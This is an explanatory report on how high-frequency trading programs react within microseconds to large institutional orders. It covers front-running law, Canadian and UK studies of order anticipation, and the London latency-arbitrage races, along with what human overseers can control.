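# How automated traders react within a second to a large institutional order, and what people can oversee

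## How a large order reaches an electronic market, and which programs see it

Pension funds, mutual funds and banks often want to buy or sell far more shares than others are offering to trade at that moment. On an electronic exchange, a program carries out such an order in pieces, and other firms' programs monitor the exchange's data and respond, often in less than a thousandth of a second. Many of these firms are high-frequency traders (HFTs), which trade their own money with very little delay and usually hold what they buy only briefly. Most of the time, their response makes the large order slightly more or less expensive to fill. Occasionally it contributes to a price collapse, as on 6 May 2010, when a program was selling 75,000 US stock-index futures contracts. The shortest collapses end before a person can act. Critics call much of this behaviour front-running, but the legal definition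 is narrower and excludes most of what the programs do.

### The order book

Every stock on an electronic exchange has an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and to sell. The exchange's central computer, the matching engine, ranks the offers by price and, at equal prices, by time of arrival. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and if nobody on the other side meets that price, the order waits in the book. A marketable order is priced to trade at once against orders already in the book. Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices.

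Take an invented share. The best waiting buyer bids $50.00, and an order arrives to buy 1,500 shares at anything up to $50.07.

| Sellers' price | Shares on offer | Shares the buyer takes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.01 | 200 | 200 | $10,002 |
| $50.02 | 300 | 300 | $15,006 |
| $50.04 | 500 | 500 | $25,020 |
| $50.07 | 1,000 | 500 | $25,035 |

The buyer pays $75,063, which is $48 more than 1,500 shares would have cost at the first price, and the cheapest remaining offer is now $50.07. This movement of the price against the order's sender is called price impact. So far the price has moved only because the buyer used up the cheaper offers, and no other trader has reacted yet. New sellers may now come in at $50.03 and bring the price back down, or the seller at $50.07 may cancel and ask for more.

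In practice, the 1,500 shares would probably not all be in one order book. The same share trades on several exchanges, and a buyer who wants all the offers has to send a separate order to each. Those orders arrive at slightly different moments, so anyone with offers waiting elsewhere can take the first trade as a warning.

### Parent and child orders

Investors split a large order into smaller ones to limit how much its size worsens the price they get. Traders call the whole order the parent order and the pieces child orders. At a typical US fund, the portfolio manager enters the parent order in a system that checks it against the fund's own rules and the regulator's. The order then goes to a broker's execution algorithm, a program that decides when, where and in what sizes to send the child orders.

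Beason and Wahal (2020), in *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, followed 2.3 million parent orders that 961 institutions gave to one broker's algorithms between 2012 and 2016. The average parent order was for $287,000, ran for 84 minutes, and produced 126 child orders, of which 38 traded. The median size was only $17,000, so some very large orders pull the average up. The algorithms switched between waiting for a seller to accept their price and paying the seller's price. The average cost, measured from the price just before the parent order began, was 7.33 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about $210 on an order of average size.

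Cost rises with size, though more slowly than the toy order book suggests. A regularity known as the square-root law puts the average price movement at

I = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

where Q is the size of the parent order, V the day's trading volume, σ the size of a normal day's price movement and Y a constant. With Y set at one, a share that moves 2% on a normal day would move 0.2% under an order for 1% of the day's volume. An order four times as large would move it 0.4%.

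One possible explanation for the square-root law is that other traders spot the parent order and raise their prices. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, tested this with Tokyo Stock Exchange records for 2012 to 2018 that identify the trading desk behind every order. They shuffled the identities at random, built false parent orders out of unrelated trades, and got the same curve. They conclude that price impact is essentially mechanical, meaning it comes from the quantity traded, regardless of who is trading or what that trader knows. This is evidence against blaming the whole cost of a large order on predatory traders, but it doesn't rule out that they contribute. An average can hide the cases in which somebody did spot the parent order. The shuffling also left the real sequence of trades in place, so a reaction to any long run of buying would show up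 in the false orders too.

### What other programs can see

Exchanges sell data feeds that list new orders, cancellations and trades, with prices, sizes and times. They also rent out space for firms' servers next to the matching engine (co-location), so the feed has less distance to travel. Deutsche Börse, which runs the German share market Xetra and the derivatives market Eurex, publishes a futures trade on its public feed a median 7.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) before it sends confirmation to the firm that sent the order, according to its *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025).

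The feed does not show the investor's name, the size of the parent order, or how much of it remains. About a quarter of the child orders in Beason and Wahal's data were also invisible, because the algorithm hid them on an exchange or sent them to a dark pool, a private venue that displays no orders.

A large order still leaves clues, such as purchases at regular intervals, repeated purchases of the same odd size, or simultaneous buying on several exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a request for views on fast trading, describes software that searches public data for such patterns. It also describes "pinging", in which a firm sends its own orders to find where a large buyer or seller is hiding.

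*Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) calls it "all but impossible" to identify real metaorders (physicists' term for parent orders) accurately in public data. Averages are easier to recover, and *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) recovers the law for Apple shares from the anonymous feed alone. But an HFT doesn't need to identify anyone. Because investors split their orders, purchases tend to follow purchases, and a program that bets on another purchase after a run of them needs to be right only slightly more often than chance.

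Even a child order that never trades may reveal information. Beason and Wahal found that in the ten seconds after an algorithm posted a waiting order that went unfilled, the price moved 0.84 basis points against the order. Part of that movement must be selection, since a waiting buy order goes unfilled when the price rises away from it. For 2.5 million waiting orders that took more than ten seconds to fill, the movement was almost zero. The true effect of posting an order probably lies between these two figures.

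### Four reactions

The simplest reaction is to cancel. A market maker offering shares at $50.02 on one exchange sees the offers at $50.01 disappear on another. If more buying follows, whoever sells at $50.02 will have sold too cheaply, so the market maker's program withdraws the offer, which traders call quote fade. In Beason and Wahal's data, the price did move against waiting orders after they traded, by about two basis points within ten seconds.

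A market maker can also keep quoting at a new price. In Tokyo, Maitrier and colleagues found that a seller whose offer had just traded tended to set the next one higher. They suggest that the seller is limiting a lopsided position, guarding against a better-informed buyer, or charging more while demand lasts. The size of the increase varied widely. "Wary" sellers raised their next offer by more than 2% of a day's normal price range after the first trade, while more competitive firms raised theirs less and supplied most of the shares that buyers took.

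Trading in the same direction is the reaction that angers investors. A firm that detects a large buyer buys too, hoping to sell after the buyer's remaining child orders have pushed up the price. This is called back-running when the firm detects the buyer from the first child orders. The firm may believe that the investor knows something about the company, or it may care only about the price impact still to come. The SEC pointed out that the firm also has some protection, because it can still sell to the large buyer if the price falls.

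A market maker that has bought 1,000 shares from a large seller usually does not want to keep them, so it sells them on, perhaps to another market maker that does not want to keep them either. Maitrier and colleagues call this a "hot potato" game and think it continues until the price has moved far enough to attract a buyer who will hold the shares. They find this account plausible but have not yet confirmed it. The market maker's sales hurt the original seller because they compete with the child orders still to come.

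Unloading can also help the investor if the firm had earlier traded ahead of the order. *The Effects of High-Frequency Anticipatory Trading* (Xu and Cheng, 2023) models a fast trader who receives a rough forecast of an investor's order, trades once before it arrives and once alongside it, and faces a penalty that grows with the square of the position left at the end. If the investor is buying, the fast trader always buys first. When the penalty is small, the fast trader then keeps buying, and the investor is always worse off. When the penalty is large, the fast trader sells shares back to the investor, who can benefit overall if the forecast is poor or if many other fast orders in the market carry no information. The effect on the investor therefore depends heavily on how much stock the fast firm is willing to hold, which outsiders cannot see.

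European data also link trading against HFTs to both higher and lower costs. In *Broker colocation and the execution costs of customer and proprietary orders*, Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide studied 11,724 large orders from May 2013. For brokers without co-location, an extra ten percentage points of trading against HFTs that sent marketable orders was associated with costs nearly five basis points higher. The same increase in trading against HFTs whose orders were waiting in the book was associated with costs more than three basis points lower. These are associations, and HFTs may be drawn to orders that would have been expensive anyway. Speed on the investor's side also seems to matter, since the extra cost of trading against HFTs that sent marketable orders was less than half as large when co-located brokers traded for their own account.

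### Front-running and order anticipation

US brokers are subject to *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions*, a rule of their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). A broker that has material, non-public information about an imminent block trade may not trade ahead of it, either for itself or for a customer it has tipped off. A block is generally 10,000 shares or more, though a note to the rule says that misusing knowledge of a smaller customer order may break other rules. An order still counts as a block if the broker fills it in small pieces, and knowledge of it remains non-public until the whole trade is complete and on the public record.

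FindKnowDo's *FINRA Suspends Broker for Sharing Block Trade Information* describes a case under the rule in which a broker told customers about coming block trades, and the customers placed 111 orders ahead of those trades. Eleven institutions lost about $71,000 in total. The broker, who had earned $127,549 in commissions on the 111 orders, accepted an 18-month suspension.

The SEC uses a different term, order anticipation, for finding a large buyer or seller without breaching a duty, misappropriating information or committing other misconduct. For example, a fund's broker breaks the rules if it buys shares ahead of the fund's parent order, because the client entrusted it with knowledge of that order. An unrelated HFT can make the same trade at the same moment without breaking the rules if it inferred the order from public trades. Order anticipation can still be harmful. The SEC quotes a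 2003 treatise that calls order anticipators "parasitic traders", and it asked the public whether faster tools had made them more common or made their strategy harder to profit from.

Public debate confuses trading on confidential knowledge of a client's order with reacting quickly to market data. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, a 2014 briefing for the US Congress, records an allegation that HFT firms front-run large orders using non-public information. The allegation depends on whether the information is in fact non-public. Exchanges are not allowed to send data to their direct feeds before they send it to the consolidated US feed, but consolidation takes a median of about half a millisecond in Beason and Wahal's data, so firms on the direct feeds see trades first. However, the direct feeds are a paid service open to others, and the firms using them have not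 received confidential information from a client.

Calling all of these reactions front-running confuses two questions. The first is whether somebody betrayed a client, which is for investigators with access to the records to determine. The second is whether exchanges should let fast firms profit from reading other people's orders, a question of market design that prosecutions will not settle. The term also does not fit cancelling or repricing, since a market maker that withdraws an offer is not trading ahead of anyone.

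### From microseconds to minutes

*Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, sorts traders in a European index future by reaction time. The fastest use programmable chips to apply simple rules, such as a price threshold, and often aim to respond in under a microsecond. Other high-frequency traders run more elaborate software and aim for single-digit microseconds. Millionths of a second decide which of the firms like these gets the trade, as they did in the races on the London Stock Exchange in 2015.

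| Time | What happens in it |
|---|---|
| 2.8 microseconds | The exchange publishes a trade and the fastest firms' responses arrive back (Deutsche Börse) |
| About 12 microseconds | An order travels from the exchange's network card to its matching engine (Deutsche Börse) |
| About a quarter of a second | A person presses a key at a signal he or she is expecting |
| Several seconds, at best | A person reads a screen, understands it and cancels an order |
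| 25 to 150 seconds | An investor's next marketable child order follows the last, on average, in Tokyo (Maitrier and colleagues) |
| 84 minutes | An average US parent order runs its course (Beason and Wahal) |

The exchange's own equipment accounts for nearly all of the 2.8 microseconds. About ten firms add less than 0.05 microseconds in the busiest products. Some start sending a reply before the price and quantity have fully arrived, then divert it to a dead address if the information is of no interest. People take part in such decisions only by writing the rules beforehand.

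The fund's trader can oversee the parent order. Before it starts, the trader can limit the price and the algorithm's share of market volume, and Beason and Wahal found that institutions use such limits heavily. While it runs, the trader can watch the child orders fill and cancel the rest, which institutions also do often. The gap between child orders is long enough for the trader to step in, but other firms' programs finish reacting to each child order well before then.

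## Canadian shares, 2013: the five milliseconds after an order is split across exchanges

Brad Katsuyama worked at the Royal Bank of Canada until 2012, rising to head of electronic trading. His screens would show enough shares on offer across several exchanges to fill a client's order, but when he sent the order he got only some of them. The other offers disappeared, or somebody else bought the shares first, and he had to pay more to finish. He concluded that when the first part of his order traded on one exchange, high-speed firms saw it and reached the other exchanges before the rest of the order did.

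Michael Lewis told Katsuyama's story in his bestseller *Flash Boys* (2014), where he described this behaviour as front-running and the US stock market as rigged. A month after the book came out, SEC chair Mary Jo White told Congress that the markets were not rigged.

Katsuyama's remedy was to make the pieces of an order arrive at the exchanges together. His team at the bank built Thor, a router, or program that chooses which exchanges to send orders to. If a message takes one millisecond to reach the nearest exchange and three to reach the farthest, Thor waits two milliseconds before sending the nearest exchange its piece. By the time a trade on one exchange becomes public, the other exchanges already have their pieces. Katsuyama later co-founded IEX, an exchange with a short built-in delay, now called a speed bump.

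### What a late arrival costs

Suppose an investor wants to buy 20,000 shares of a company. Two exchanges, A and B, each show 10,000 shares on offer at $10.01, and the next offers on B are at $10.03. The investor's broker sends an order for 10,000 shares to each exchange. The order for A arrives first and fills. Fast firms learn of the trade from A's data feed and have perhaps two milliseconds before the second order reaches B. If the market maker on B cancels its offer in that time, or another firm buys the 10,000 shares, the lowest offer left on B when the second order arrives is $10.03.

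The investor pays $100,100 on A and $100,300 on B, a total of $200,400. If both orders had arrived together, the shares would have cost $200,200. The extra $200 is about 10 basis points of the order, which is more than the average cost of a whole parent order in Beason and Wahal's US data.

The investor loses the same amount whether the offer on B was cancelled or bought, but different people gain. A firm that bought the shares at $10.01 can offer them at $10.03 and make $200. A market maker that cancelled its offer earns nothing from cancelling, and the investor pays the higher price to whoever was already asking $10.03. An investor who looks only at the price paid therefore can't tell whether anyone traded ahead of the order.

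### The Canadian records

Measuring how often this happens requires knowing who sent each order, which the public feeds don't show. For their 2017 slides, *"Modern" Market Makers*, Malinova and Park used records from IIROC, the body that then policed Canadian trading. The records cover all Canadian share markets and replace each trader's name with a code, so researchers can follow the same trader across exchanges. The slides cover the 30 most frequently traded shares that had no listing abroad, from March to May 2013.

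Canada was a good place to study this because its brokers often had to split orders. Its order protection rule required them to send orders to whichever marketplace displayed the best price. The rule took effect in 2011, according to *Canada Seeks Revamp of Order Protection Rule* (Flanagan, 2014). In the example above, a broker who had bought all the shares at $10.01 on A could not pay $10.02 there while B still showed shares at $10.01.

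Malinova and Park identified fast traders by their behaviour in 307 securities in January and February 2013. They looked for traders who regularly cancelled orders very soon after sending them, sent and cancelled most of their orders just after somebody else had acted, and responded quickly to a daily announcement about the surplus of orders waiting for the closing auction. About 82 of some 4,900 traders qualified.

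They define a multi-market trade as one in which the same trader sends marketable orders to separate exchanges within five milliseconds. They then looked for reactions by fast traders on a different exchange from the trade, again within five milliseconds. After a purchase, a fast trader could react by cancelling an offer to sell (quote fade) or sending a marketable order to buy. Five milliseconds was long enough for a program to react at the time. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) cites research in which traders on Nasdaq responded to changes in the order book in two to three milliseconds.

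According to the slides, a fast trader cancelled an order on another exchange after almost 50% of all trades, and more often after multi-market trades. After 20% of multi-market trades, a marketable order in the same direction followed on another exchange.

*Trading Across Fragmented Markets*, an undated abstract for a talk on the same research, has higher figures. Cancellations "at sub-human speeds" followed 90% of multi-market trades, and marketable orders in the same direction followed 45%. Clusters made up of the original trades and these reactions accounted for 67% of the dollar volume. The 90% covers only multi-market trades while the 50% covers all trades, so those two figures don't conflict. But the 20% and the 45% both describe multi-market trades, so the researchers must have changed the sample, the time limit or the definition of a reaction between versions. Averaging the two sets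 or reading the difference as a trend would be a mistake.

### Does the reaction cause the price to move?

In *'Sniping' in Fragmented Markets* (2020), the third version of their research, Malinova and Park found that trades split across exchanges had twice the price impact of trades on a single exchange. One explanation is that people who trade on several exchanges at once are better informed. If they know something about the company, the price should move further after they trade, and fast firms are right to react more strongly.

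Better information and larger order size don't seem to fully explain why orders split across exchanges move prices more. Canadian records identify small investors' orders by an order type that only they can use, and these orders also had a larger impact when a broker split them. Few people think small investors know much that the rest of the market doesn't. Split orders are larger on average, but when Malinova and Park compared orders of similar size, the split ones still moved the price more.

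The extra impact was concentrated in the orders that other traders immediately followed with marketable orders of their own. Just fourteen traders sent most of these follow-up orders. The 2017 slides include the informal summary "HFT makes your trade look fat". Subtracting the trades in the opposite direction from those in the investor's direction gives a total that looks like a much larger order.

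This correlation may exist because the fourteen traders were good at recognising orders after which the price was going to rise anyway. To test this, Malinova and Park studied what happened when two of the three main Canadian markets began sharing a data centre. Messages between them no longer had to travel from one site to another, so a fast firm that saw part of an order trade on one market could no longer reach the other before the rest of the order. The move gave ordinary investors no particular reason to change how they traded.

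Malinova and Park compared the price impact of split orders with that of single-exchange orders before and after the move, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both kinds of order equally. The impact of split orders fell relative to that of single-exchange orders. If fast traders had only been speeding up price changes that would have happened anyway, the move should have made little difference to price impact. Malinova and Park therefore concluded that the fast traders' reactions had been pushing prices further than the original trades warranted.

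The exchanges had used geography to do roughly what Katsuyama did with delays, and the result supports his account of the problem. But this is one event in one country, and the move hampered cancelling as well as buying, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the harm done by each. A smaller price impact also doesn't mean that investors came out ahead. Malinova and Park expected market makers to respond to the move by offering fewer shares, and perhaps by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, because they could no longer avoid having their orders filled on both exchanges.

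### Why a market maker offers the same shares twice

High-frequency firms had taken over market making on most exchanges by the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on trading. So the firm that cancels in the example is probably a market maker, and it may have an ordinary reason. It may want to sell 10,000 shares in total but not know whether the next buyer will come to A or B, so it offers 10,000 on each and cancels one offer when the other fills.

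Malinova and Park give this explanation themselves in their slides, where they describe the cancellation as a way to avoid overtrading, "not 'bait-and-switch'". They also say that some purchases may follow another purchase because a market maker that has just sold many shares buys some back at once to even out its position.

A market maker may also withdraw its offer on B because the purchase on A suggests that the shares are worth more than $10.01. In that case the firm was willing to sell on both exchanges at the old price until the purchase raised its estimate of the shares' value.

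Using data from the London Stock Exchange and four competitors, van Kervel (2015) showed that sizeable cancellations on rival exchanges follow a trade. In van Kervel's model, only some traders are fast enough to take the offers on two exchanges at once. The model predicts that where there are more of these fast traders, market makers offer fewer shares overall and cancel less after a trade. Van Kervel found both patterns in the data. The first makes sense because a market maker facing a fast buyer is likely to sell on both exchanges before it can cancel. The second probably follows from the first, because there are fewer surplus offers to cancel.

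Researchers disagree about which of the two motives van Kervel's results support. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* summarises a 2012 version of his paper as evidence of duplicate orders. In *Duplicated Orders, Swift Cancellations, and Fast Market Making in Fragmented Markets*, Degryse, De Winne and colleagues (2025) interpret the published model as one in which every offer is genuine and market makers cancel only because a trade has given them new information.

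To separate the motives, Degryse and colleagues followed individual firms across exchanges. Their data cover about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages in 91 shares from nine European countries in May 2013, on each share's home exchange and three newer rivals (BATS, Chi-X and Turquoise). When a firm's offer traded on one exchange, they measured how much the same firm's offers on another exchange shrank within a 10-millisecond window. They subtracted any reduction caused by trades and counted the rest as voluntary cancellation. They also checked whether the firm's offer came back at a different price in the next 10 milliseconds, which would suggest that the firm was repricing the offer rather than cancelling a duplicate.

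After its order traded, a firm cancelled on average about 19% of the traded quantity on each other exchange where it had a similar order, and 59% across all of those exchanges together. At the 19% rate, the invented investor's seller would withdraw about 1,900 of its shares on B after the first 10,000 traded on A. The example, in which the seller withdraws all 10,000, is much harsher than the European average.

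The cancelled duplicates were an even smaller fraction of all the shares on offer across the exchanges, around 4%. This is compatible with the Canadian finding that cancellations follow almost half of all trades, because the two studies measured different things. Degryse and colleagues counted shares, while Malinova and Park counted how often a cancellation followed a trade, so a firm that withdrew 100 shares counted as much as one that withdrew 10,000. Neither study found that anything close to 90% of the offers were fake, though an investor could easily think so after reading that cancellations follow 90% of split trades.

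Several details in the European data fit the market-making explanation. High-frequency firms and firms trading for their own account cancelled the most duplicates. Firms posted slightly fewer duplicates when they held a large position, so they don't seem to have used them to sell unwanted shares quickly. They also posted fewer when many investors were using routers that send orders to several exchanges at once, as one would expect if the main risk of offering the same shares twice is having to sell them twice.

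Where high-frequency firms cancelled more duplicate orders on the home exchanges, slow traders paid more to trade there, although the effect was small both in money and statistically. Traders who used algorithms but were not high-frequency firms also paid more on the home exchanges, but less on the newer ones. High-frequency firms paid less on both. Degryse and colleagues think the harm is too small to outweigh the benefits that earlier research found from competition between exchanges.

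### The same question in London

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, tested the *Flash Boys* allegation more directly. In *Are high-frequency traders anticipating the order flow?*, Aquilina and Ysusi (2016) combined the 2013 order books of the London Stock Exchange, BATS and Chi-X for 120 UK shares. These exchanges together handled about 85% of on-exchange trading. Their data included the name of the exchange member behind every order. They classed 26 members as HFTs and compared them with "pure non-HFTs", firms that neither traded at high speed nor gave high-speed clients a direct connection to the exchanges.

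Aquilina and Ysusi looked for cases where one of the slower firms sent orders for the same share to two exchanges within a few milliseconds. They then checked whether an HFT had acted to its own advantage between the two orders, such as by cancelling or changing its best offer, or by buying. HFTs do these things all day, so some would fall in the gap by chance. To account for this, they also measured how often HFTs did these things between any two orders in the same direction, including orders from unrelated firms.

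| Gap between the slower firm's two orders | How often an HFT cancelled, changed its offer or traded in the gap |
|---|---|
| Same millisecond | Less than 2% |
| One millisecond | Less than 6.5% |
| Two or three milliseconds | Less than 4% |

The one-millisecond figure is too high because the exchanges' clocks could disagree by about a millisecond, so the researchers had to include activity from before the first order as well as after it. None of the figures differed significantly from the chance rate. The researchers also looked at whole strings of orders, in case an HFT needed to see two trades before it could guess the third. The frequency stayed below 7% and again matched the chance rate. The researchers found no evidence that HFTs were systematically getting in front of the second order.

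This seems to contradict the Canadian result, and different rules may be part of the reason. The UK had no order protection rule, so brokers could weigh speed and the likelihood of a fill as well as price. After a trade on one exchange, nobody could be sure that the broker would go to the next exchange for more shares. In Canada, fast firms could use the rule to predict where the rest of a large order was likely to go.

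Aquilina and Ysusi also point to the short distances between London's exchanges, whose computers were within a few miles of each other. A message took microseconds to cross between them, which left little time to exploit. Of the orders that slower firms sent to more than one exchange within a second, about 35% arrived in the same millisecond and about 80% arrived within four milliseconds. A few firms regularly sent their orders several milliseconds apart, which would have made them easier to anticipate. But other traders see only anonymous orders and can't tell when one of those firms is buying.

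The two studies also use different time windows. The London study looked for a reaction before the second order arrived. The Canadian definition includes any reaction within five milliseconds, and some of those reactions must have come after the last piece of the order had traded. These late reactions could not have taken shares from the current child order, though they could have raised the price of the investor's next one.

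A weakness of the London study is that it counted large investment banks as neither HFTs nor pure non-HFTs, because a bank's own fast trading and its trading for clients appear under the same name. Many pension and mutual funds trade through those banks. The pure non-HFTs made up 74% of the firms in the data but only about 7% of the trading. The study is reassuring about smaller brokers but provides less evidence about the kind of order that Katsuyama was sending.

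### From milliseconds to seconds

Over longer periods, Aquilina and Ysusi did find patterns that would fit anticipation. They examined the ten trades before each trade that a slower firm had started with an HFT on the other side. The same HFT had started about 4% of those earlier trades when the slower firm's trade was small or medium-sized, and about 8% when it was among the largest. This pattern would appear if HFTs bought shares to sell them to a large buyer a moment later.

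Another test ranked the shares every second by how heavily HFTs were buying them with marketable orders. HFT buying of the top tenth jumped in that second and then levelled off. The slower firms kept buying for the next 30 seconds, and the price kept rising. The pattern was reversed for the shares that HFTs sold most.

The HFTs may have predicted that the slower firms were going to buy, or everyone may have been responding to the same news. If a company announces good results, an HFT can buy within milliseconds, while a fund manager's broker may take half a minute. The data will look the same as if the HFT had predicted the fund manager's order. Aquilina and Ysusi said they could not tell these explanations apart. A similar study of Nasdaq data from 2009 had found a stronger pattern, perhaps because US orders were easier to predict or because investors had learned to hide their orders better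 by 2013.

Investors themselves caused some of the predictability. Just after the start of each second, both HFTs and slower firms sent noticeably more than the 0.1% of their marketable orders per millisecond that random timing would produce. The HFTs' peak came slightly before the slower firms'. There were also bursts of trading on the hour and half-hour. Scheduled news may explain some of these, but programs that run on a fixed, easily detected timetable probably explain others.

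Even firm proof of anticipation would not show whether it harms society. Aquilina and Ysusi give the example of a fund manager who buys shares because research suggests that a company's earnings will beat expectations. If HFTs push the price up before the fund has finished buying, the fund earns less from its research. Society loses if the research found something that nobody else would have, since funds will do less research of this kind, but if the company was about to publish the same figures anyway, the price has merely adjusted a little early. Anticipation over hours, which can be studied using Swedish records, differs from a race between two exchanges.

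### How much of this is front-running?

The fast firms in these studies were reacting to trades that had already taken place, so hardly any of this activity is front-running in the legal sense. None of the studies found a broker misusing a client's order, but none was designed to look for that.

The loose sense fits one case fairly well. A firm sees the first 10,000 shares trade on A, buys the 10,000 on B before the second piece of the investor's order arrives, and offers them back at a higher price. The firm is back-running the first piece and also getting ahead of the second. The Canadian evidence makes it likely that something like this was raising investors' costs in 2013, and that a few traders did most of it. But the 20% and 45% figures don't measure how often it happened, because they include market makers buying back shares they had just sold and firms that bought too late to get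 ahead of the second piece.

Malinova and Park seem to have become more willing to assign blame as their work went on. In their 2017 slides, they wrote that they "do not intend to imply nefarious behavior" and asked the audience to suggest better terminology. By 2020 they had put "sniping" in their paper's title. On the evidence, market makers who cancel their orders are more innocent than traders who snipe, and it would be unfair to the market makers to use one word for both.

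These percentages are a poor guide to what a Canadian investor would face today. The Canadian, European and UK data are from 2013, and van Kervel's must be older, since a version of that paper was circulating in 2012. The Canadian rules have also changed. Flanagan (2016), in *OPR Changes May Bring 'Upheaval' to Bay Street*, reported that from October of that year institutional traders would no longer have to deal with marketplaces that handled less than 2.5% of Canadian volume. Fast firms now respond in microseconds, and brokers have had years to copy Katsuyama's idea. The basic problem remains, though, wherever one piece of an order arrives late enough for somebody to react to an earlier one.

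### What people could control

Five milliseconds is about a fiftieth of the time a person needs to press a key in response to an expected signal, so nobody at the fund, the broker or the exchange could have stepped in. All the useful decisions were made earlier. The broker could time the pieces to arrive together, or send fewer of them. The exchanges chose where to put their computers, and in Canada that choice affected what investors paid. Regulators required brokers to send orders wherever the price was best, which protected investors from worse prices but made the brokers' next move easier to guess. Speed bumps and batch auctions, discussed as remedies for the races in London, would also have to be in place before the order arrived.

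Afterwards, an investor could tell that quotes had faded by comparing the shares displayed when its order left with the shares it received, but not who had cancelled or bought, or why. IIROC's records linked most of the follow-on trades to fourteen traders, whom the research identified only by code. The London regulator had the firms' names, but it could not be certain which order came first when two exchanges recorded orders within a millisecond of each other.

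## London shares, 2015: races decided in millionths of a second

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) wanted to know how often fast firms compete to trade at a price they all know is out of date. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, they used records from the London Stock Exchange, where a single clock had timed every message, so disagreements between exchanges' clocks didn't matter.

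Economists call this latency arbitrage. Suppose the price of US stock-index futures jumps in Chicago. Fast firms know that London shares are about to follow, but for an instant some sellers in London are still offering shares at the old price. The first firm to reach those offers gets a bargain, which traders call sniping a stale quote. Unlike a fund manager with original research, the winner knows nothing its rivals don't. In 2016 the head of a lobby group for high-frequency traders called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth", and nobody then had the data to settle the question.

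### The losers leave no trace

A firm that arrives too late to buy changes nothing in the order book, so its attempt doesn't appear in an exchange's ordinary data feed. The feed therefore doesn't show whether other firms tried to make the same purchase.

The messages between an exchange and its members also record the failed attempts in a race. Fast firms mostly send immediate-or-cancel orders, which trade at once or expire. The exchange notifies the sender when such an order expires, and notifies a market maker when its cancellation came too late. The Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain all such messages for the 350 largest UK shares between 17 August and 16 October 2015. After dropping a day of corrupted data, Aquilina and colleagues had 43 trading days and about 2.2 billion messages.

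### One race, message by message

In another invented example, a market maker bids £4.99 for a share and offers 400 shares at £5.00. Index futures rise, and the share is now worth about a penny more. Firms A and B each send an order to buy 400 shares at £5.00, and the market maker sends a message to cancel its offer. A's order reaches the edge of the exchange's network first, B's arrives 7 microseconds later, and the cancellation arrives 40 microseconds after A's order.

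Each message passes through one of several gateways, computers that check it for errors and excessive risk. A sequencer then merges the messages into one queue, and the matching engine processes them one at a time. A gets the 400 shares, B's order expires, and the market maker learns that it was too late to cancel. The exchange typically takes about 150 microseconds to send A its result.

The first message to arrive doesn't always win, because some gateways are momentarily slower than others. In about 4% of the real races, the first losing message reached the exchange before the first successful one.

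A moment later, the market maker bids £5.00 and offers shares at £5.01. Valued at the midpoint of £5.005, A's shares have gained half a penny each, or £2 in total. This is close to the London average for the 100 largest shares, where a race was worth about half a tick, or £1.95 (a tick is the smallest permitted price step). But in 29% of races, the winner would have had a loss at the price ten seconds later.

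### How close together is a race?

Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race when at least two participants acted on the same offer or bid, at least one of them was trying to trade, at least one succeeded, and at least one failed. The participants also had to act at the same time, which is harder to define because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant.

The researchers checked whether the second participant could have been reacting to the first. They took the time the exchange needed to answer the first message and added 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction to such an answer in their data. This window averaged about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500. A message that arrived within it must have been a response to something other than the first message.

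By this definition, the average share among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Coincidence can't explain that many, because if the relevant messages had arrived at random, two would have landed within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day. The most common gap between the first success and the first failure was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. Races in a typical large share took up 0.043 seconds of the day and accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

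The totals depend heavily on the definition, though.

| What counts as a race | Races per day in a large share | Share of all trading | Winners' profits, in basis points of all trading | Estimated fall in trading costs without races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two participants within 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Three participants within the main window | 229 | 12% | 0.29 | 10% |
| Two participants within the main window | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
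| Two participants within 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| Two participants within 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

The wider windows include races between firms with unequal equipment, but also messages that may be reactions to the first trade. Even the widest window misses any race in which the slower firm saw that it was too late and sent nothing. The main estimate is a sensible middle choice, but quoting the 17% without its range would be a mistake.

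### Six firms and everyone else

Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for more than 80% of the losses. They were racing one another all day, and each often lost.

Market makers rarely cancelled their out-of-date orders in time. An average race had about three attempts to trade within 500 microseconds and only 0.4 attempts to cancel, and an attempt to trade won 90% of races. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the shares that changed hands in races. They tried to cancel in less than 8% of the races in which they had an order at stake, compared with 35% for the top six, probably because most of them learned that their price was out of date only when somebody traded against it. Four of the top six took about five times as many shares in races as they supplied.

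A pension fund can lose money in these races directly, because its execution algorithm often leaves child orders waiting in the book, where a fast firm can snipe them as easily as a market maker's. The London data don't show how many of the stale orders belonged to investors. The fund also pays indirectly, because market makers who expect to lose money in races charge everyone else more.

The cost estimate is based on this second effect. Race profits equalled 0.53 basis points of trading volume outside races. Traders paid on average just over 3 basis points relative to the midpoint, so market makers who no longer had to cover these losses could in theory charge about 17% less. On a £250,000 order, 0.53 basis points is about £13. That is small compared with the roughly 7 basis points that Beason and Wahal found for whole parent orders in the US. Aquilina and colleagues say that ordinary households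 needn't worry about it when planning their savings.

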